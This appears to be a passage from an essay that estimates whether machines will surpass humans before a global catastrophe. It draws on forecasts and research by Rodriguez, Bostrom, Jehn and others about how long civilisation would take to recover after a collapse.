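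Some of this danger may come from progress itself, whether fast or slow. Suppose that λ is 0.2% a year from ordinary causes plus a tenth of μ from AI. If μ is 5%, λ rises to 0.7% and the chance that a setback comes first rises from 4% to 12%. If μ is 0.5%, λ is 0.25% and the chance rises from 29% to 33%. Faster progress still lowers the chance, but not below 9% (0.1/1.1), because the danger from AI rises in proportion to μ.

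Participants in the tournament also linked AI to higher risk. In a later survey, the superforecasters who responded gave a median estimate of a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if human-level AI arrived by 2070. They had earlier given AI a 0.225% chance of causing extinction, without assuming that human-level AI would arrive. For experts, Hadshar reports figures of 6% and 2%. But much of that extra risk may come after machines surpass humans, so it can't simply be added to λ.

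### Prinz's objection

Prinz argues that people may well destroy themselves before machines surpass them. Under the formula, extinction is more likely than not to come first only if λ is greater than μ. Even with the experts' figure of 0.08% a year, machines would have to take more than about 1,250 years on average to surpass humans. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the experts' figure puts that threshold at about 350 years. Prinz could be right if these forecasts are far too optimistic, or if human-level AI is centuries away.

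Chalmers's conditional claim doesn't commit him to any value of λ, but someone who drops the condition has to accept a lower probability. A person who is 90% sure of the conditional claim, accepts the superforecasters' estimate of catastrophe and sets μ at 0.5% should be only about 73% sure (90% × 81%) that machines will surpass humans before any such catastrophe.

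## Would a setback end the trend or only delay it?

A worldwide collapse could delay the rise of technology by decades to thousands of years, and might end it. There is good evidence that some people would survive such a collapse and go back to farming. There is much less evidence that their descendants would rebuild the industries that AI depends on, because nobody has ever had to rebuild them.

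### Dying out, rebuilding or collapsing again

Bostrom considers what could follow a global collapse of civilisation. Humanity might die out, recover permanently, or rebuild and collapse repeatedly. If people survived but could never rebuild, he would count that as an existential catastrophe too, but he finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that would have this result. His difficulty is only weak evidence that civilisation would recover, since people have had little practice at imagining global collapses.

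He has a better argument against an endless cycle of collapse and recovery. The cause would have to bring down every advanced civilisation, so it couldn't be bad luck or a flaw that some society might correct. It also could never be severe enough to kill everyone. It would have to keep civilisation between two limits forever, as a thermostat does with temperature.

Suppose each new civilisation has a 10% chance of becoming stable and a 2% chance of dying out, and otherwise collapses and starts again. The chance that the cycle is still running after 50 rounds is 0.88^50, or less than 0.2%. The chance that it eventually ends in stability rather than extinction is five in six.

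This works only if the chance of becoming stable doesn't shrink from one attempt to the next. If it halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of ever succeeding is only about 19%, even with unlimited attempts and no risk of extinction. It might shrink because each civilisation uses up resources that the next one needs. It might also shrink if technological development keeps making the world more fragile until a complete collapse is almost certain, a hypothesis Arepo describes in *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*.

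Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, said in a 2025 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification that settlements tend to start out equal, that power then attracts more power, and that societies often become unstable once they are very unequal. This pattern could also recur, but it alone doesn't limit how far technology can advance, because the world's best technology improved over thousands of years despite such collapses.

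The argument from the long trend could still hold even if civilisations collapsed and recovered endlessly. Machines have to surpass humans only once, so the argument would fail only if every civilisation collapsed before that point. Today's machines already outperform people at many tasks, so a later civilisation that regained today's level might not have much further to go.

### Societies that recovered

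Europe's population took about two centuries to recover from the Black Death, according to the video series A Happier World. Technology kept advancing in the meantime. Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable metal type by about 1450, when Europe still had fewer people than before the plague. Some historians think the plague helped technology advance, because it made labour scarce and expensive, which gave employers a reason to want machines.

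The plague is an imperfect guide because it left fields, tools and buildings intact and killed only about a tenth of the world's population.

Germany and Japan lost much more of their industry in the Second World War. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Japan's output halved between 1944 and 1945, and that Germany's fell by about two-thirds between 1944 and 1946. Both countries then grew by roughly 10% a year and were back at their wartime peaks by the mid-1950s. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima and at least partly destroyed 90% of the city's buildings. Some trains and water pumps were running again within days, and the population had recovered within a decade.

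But these countries had outside help. The United States sent food and money, and later bought their exports. After a global collapse, no undamaged country would be left to send aid. Germany and Japan also still had most of their engineers, managers and skilled workers, and West German industry had more machinery at the end of the war than in the mid-1930s, despite the bombing. Their recoveries show how fast people can rebuild after losing output if they still have the knowledge needed to produce it.

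Recovery was far slower where a whole political order fell. The city of Rome did not regain its ancient population until the 1930s, some 1,400 years later. By then technology had advanced far beyond what the Romans had, largely because other societies had kept developing it.

### How many people would have to survive?

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez (2020) asked whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. She considered three disasters of increasing severity. The world then had about eight billion people.

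| Killed at first | Other damage | Alive at first | Able to survive long term | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 4 billion | Millions to hundreds of millions | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | 800 million | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | 800,000 | Tens to hundreds of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

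Rodriguez thinks losing half the population probably wouldn't cause a collapse everywhere. If it did, billions of people would compete for supplies that would last them a year at most, and many would die from violence or hunger. The same supplies might last a much smaller population for a decade, giving them time to learn to farm and fish. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

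Many of the survivors could die from not knowing how to feed themselves. More than a hundred members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for generations, because they didn't know how to hunt there. But the world has between one and two billion subsistence farmers, who already know how to grow food where they live.

Rodriguez also points out that many separate groups would have to die out. Suppose eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all 800 die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000.

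That calculation assumes the groups' fates are independent, which she acknowledges is only partly true. If there were a 5% chance of a second disaster that killed everyone, such as a new engineered disease, the risk of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were. She left second disasters out of her analysis and spent only an hour or two researching whether violence would continue. Her conclusion that some people would survive seems sound for a single disaster, since people lived in almost every climate for thousands of years without electricity or industry.

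### How long would rebuilding take?

In a draft from 2019 and 2020, later published with a warning that it was out of date, Rodriguez assumed the worst case short of extinction, in which survivors go back to hunting and gathering. She expected them to farm again within years if the climate allowed it. People invented farming independently in several regions after the climate became stable about 11,700 years ago, which suggests that inventing it doesn't take extraordinary luck.

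Industry is harder to judge because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines, but its growth later stalled. That could mean that industry was likely to develop somewhere eventually, or that it required conditions so rare that even Song China didn't have them all.

Rodriguez therefore tried two assumptions. If Britain industrialised at about the expected time, farming societies would take about 10,000 years on average to do so. If there was only a 10% chance of industrialising that early, the average would be about 90,000 years. She then estimated how much faster or slower survivors would industrialise than people did the first time.

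| What would differ the second time | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge from books and memory | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Reluctance to use technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast, so it would take 100 to 3,700 years under the favourable assumption and 1,000 to 33,000 years under the other.

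Most of the survivors' speed comes from institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method, but Rodriguez calls the figure for their contribution very speculative. Without that contribution, survivors would progress at between half and nine times the original speed, and even her favourable range would become about 1,100 to 18,000 years.

She also puts the odds of recovery at 97% to 99.99%, counting only the risk that a natural disaster kills everyone before the recovery is complete. She assumes that people would eventually rebuild if they had enough time, which is the point in dispute, and she leaves out man-made disasters. She has since come to think that permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

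*How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) estimates the recovery time from how long societies have typically taken to complete each stage of development. Going from hunting and gathering to established farming took about 2,000 years, reaching a complex pre-industrial state took about 2,500 more, and industrialising took another 500. The total is 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. If survivors kept a pre-industrial way of life, they would need only the last 500 years.

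Jehn's figures describe societies that completed each stage, so they can't show how many would fail. He thinks survivors would probably recover to a pre-industrial level within a few thousand years, but is quite unsure whether they would get further. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, but it could copy machines from countries that were already industrial. Survivors would have ruins and books to copy from, which is more than the first inventors had, but no working factories to visit or suppliers to buy from.

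### What could stop them?

#### Coal, oil and metals

People have already taken much of the coal, oil and ore that was easiest to reach. The well that began America's oil industry in 1859 was only about 21 metres deep, while companies now drill beneath the sea floor. Survivors would need energy to build the machines that could reach what is left.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill considers a disaster that kills 99% of people and leaves 80 million, about as many as were alive in 2500 BC. As A Happier World summarises his case, survivors would probably industrialise again, because they would have tools, buildings and written knowledge that people then lacked. But recovery could take centuries, and it would be extremely hard if the easily reached coal were gone. He gives this as a reason to stop burning coal now.

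Some of that coal is still there. Rodriguez notes that a single American surface mine produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850. Survivors could also burn charcoal, which gets hot enough to make iron, and a small population would have plenty of land for growing trees. Researchers fitted a generator to a traditional windmill and got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, over half the energy that supports an average American's way of life.

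Metals are less of a problem than fuel, because using them doesn't destroy them. Cities and rubbish dumps contain huge amounts of refined metal that people could melt down. But steel rusts, so less of it would be left if recovery took thousands of years.

Together, these replies make one recovery plausible without much new coal. They give less support for a second or third, and Rodriguez herself doubts that enough resources would remain after many collapses.

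#### Lost know-how

Rodriguez estimates that about 80,000 of the world's 2.6 million libraries are in countries that have very dry regions and would be unlikely to be involved in a nuclear war. Books there could last for centuries.

But people don't always recover a technique just because they can see its results. The Romans' way of making concrete largely disappeared for more than a thousand years, even though the Pantheon was still standing. Modern manuals are much better than the few detailed instructions the Romans left, but even good records can leave out something essential, as happened with Fogbank. In modern industry, unwritten knowledge is also spread among thousands of specialists. In a small, scattered population, many specialities would have nobody left to teach them.

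Leftover objects can replace some of the missing skill. It took two or three centuries of improvements to make the first precise metal screw thread, but anyone who salvages one can use it to cut more. Survivors with a solar panel and a working computer might also ask a downloaded AI model to explain a process step by step. This would mainly help the first generation, since computers and their storage fail within decades. The model would also lack some of the unwritten knowledge that is missing from the books.

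#### A market large enough for chips

Advanced chips would be among the last things to return, because they need a large market as well as many suppliers. A leading chip factory costs about $20 billion, or $2.50 per person in a world of eight billion. If only 80 million people survived, it would cost $250 per person, not counting the cost of the mines, chemical plants and machine makers that supply the factory.

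A population growing by 1% a year would take about 460 years to recover from 80 million to eight billion. It might not grow at all if birth rates stayed as low as they now are in many countries. But birth rates might rise again if people went back to farming and lost modern contraception.

But survivors wouldn't need the most advanced chips to start computing again. The first commercial chips, in the 1960s, came from a much smaller industry that sold them at high prices, largely to the American military and space programme. Simpler chips would make AI slower and more expensive, which would lengthen the delay but wouldn't necessarily prevent AI from being developed.

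#### People who don't want to rebuild

Survivors of a disaster caused by technology might reject the society that produced it. Jehn writes that they might take that society's ruins as an inspiration or as a warning.

Kemp's work suggests a different reason, which is that people who live better after an empire falls have little reason to rebuild it. *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025) draws on a database of more than 440 societies from the past 5,000 years. According to the abstract of an earlier talk, NDIAS's *EHUM Talk* (2023), collapses have usually been good for most people, but this is set to change. One difference is that a Roman peasant could go on growing food without an emperor, while most people in a modern city depend on deliveries.

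Rodriguez replies that a refusal would end progress only if every group of survivors kept to it forever. A group that took up useful technology would be richer and better armed than its neighbours, and enforcing a ban on the whole world would itself require advanced technology. She adds that people can industrialise in many ways, so survivors who gave up fossil fuels could still build an industrial society on wind and water power.

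Her reply is strong for technology in general but weaker for AI. People who blamed AI for the collapse could rebuild every other technology and ban only AI. They would still have to keep the ban for as long as civilisation lasted, but would start with a vivid reason for it, which no government has today.

Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk, summarized his 2023 chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* in a comment on A Happier World's script. He thinks a collapse would be unlikely to cause extinction or to be permanent, though he can't rule out either. He considers it more important which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse for further progress than today's. For example, people who suppressed research could rule a world that had regained modern industry.

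### How long would the delay be?

If output falls to a fraction *f* of its old level and then grows at a rate *g*, the time it takes to recover is

*T* = ln(1/*f*)/*g*.

If growth then continues at its old rate, *T* is also how far the world will stay behind its original path. The table uses three growth rates. Germany and Japan grew by roughly 10% a year after the war. By Bostrom's figures, world output per person grew by slightly more than 2% a year in the twentieth century, and world population, a rough guide to output before industry, grew by just under 0.1% a year between AD 1 and 1835.

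| Loss of output | Recovery at 10% a year | At 2% a year | At 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 years | 35 years | 690 years |
| 90% | 23 years | 115 years | 2,300 years |
| 99% | 46 years | 230 years | 4,600 years |

The length of the delay depends more on how fast the economy grows after the disaster than on how much the disaster destroys. A society that lost 99% of its output but rebuilt as fast as post-war Germany would recover long before one that lost half and grew at the pre-industrial rate. The growth rate depends in turn on what survivors still know and can still make.

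Output can fall without technology falling. If nine-tenths of all people died but no knowledge was lost, technology would stay at the same level, though there would be only a tenth as many researchers to improve it. If the population then grew by 1% a year, it would take 230 years to recover. In that time, researchers would do as much work as today's researchers would do in 90 years, so progress would end up about 140 years behind. This is close to the 115 years in the table, but AI could fall further behind, because a world with half its old output might have no advanced chips.

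AI Impacts' December 2024 survey estimated a 50% chance that machines would surpass humans at every task by 2042. A 35-year delay would move that date to 2077, still within this century. A 115-year delay would move it to 2157, too late for "this century" but not for "within centuries". A 2,300-year delay would move it to the forty-fourth century, too late for both.

Machines could still surpass humans *some day* after any of these delays. A longer delay gives natural disasters more time to kill everyone, but even at a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance of natural extinction in 2,300 years is less than 3%. A greater threat is that the recovery stops permanently at farming or simple industry. Nobody can reliably estimate that risk, because there has been only one Industrial Revolution to learn from.
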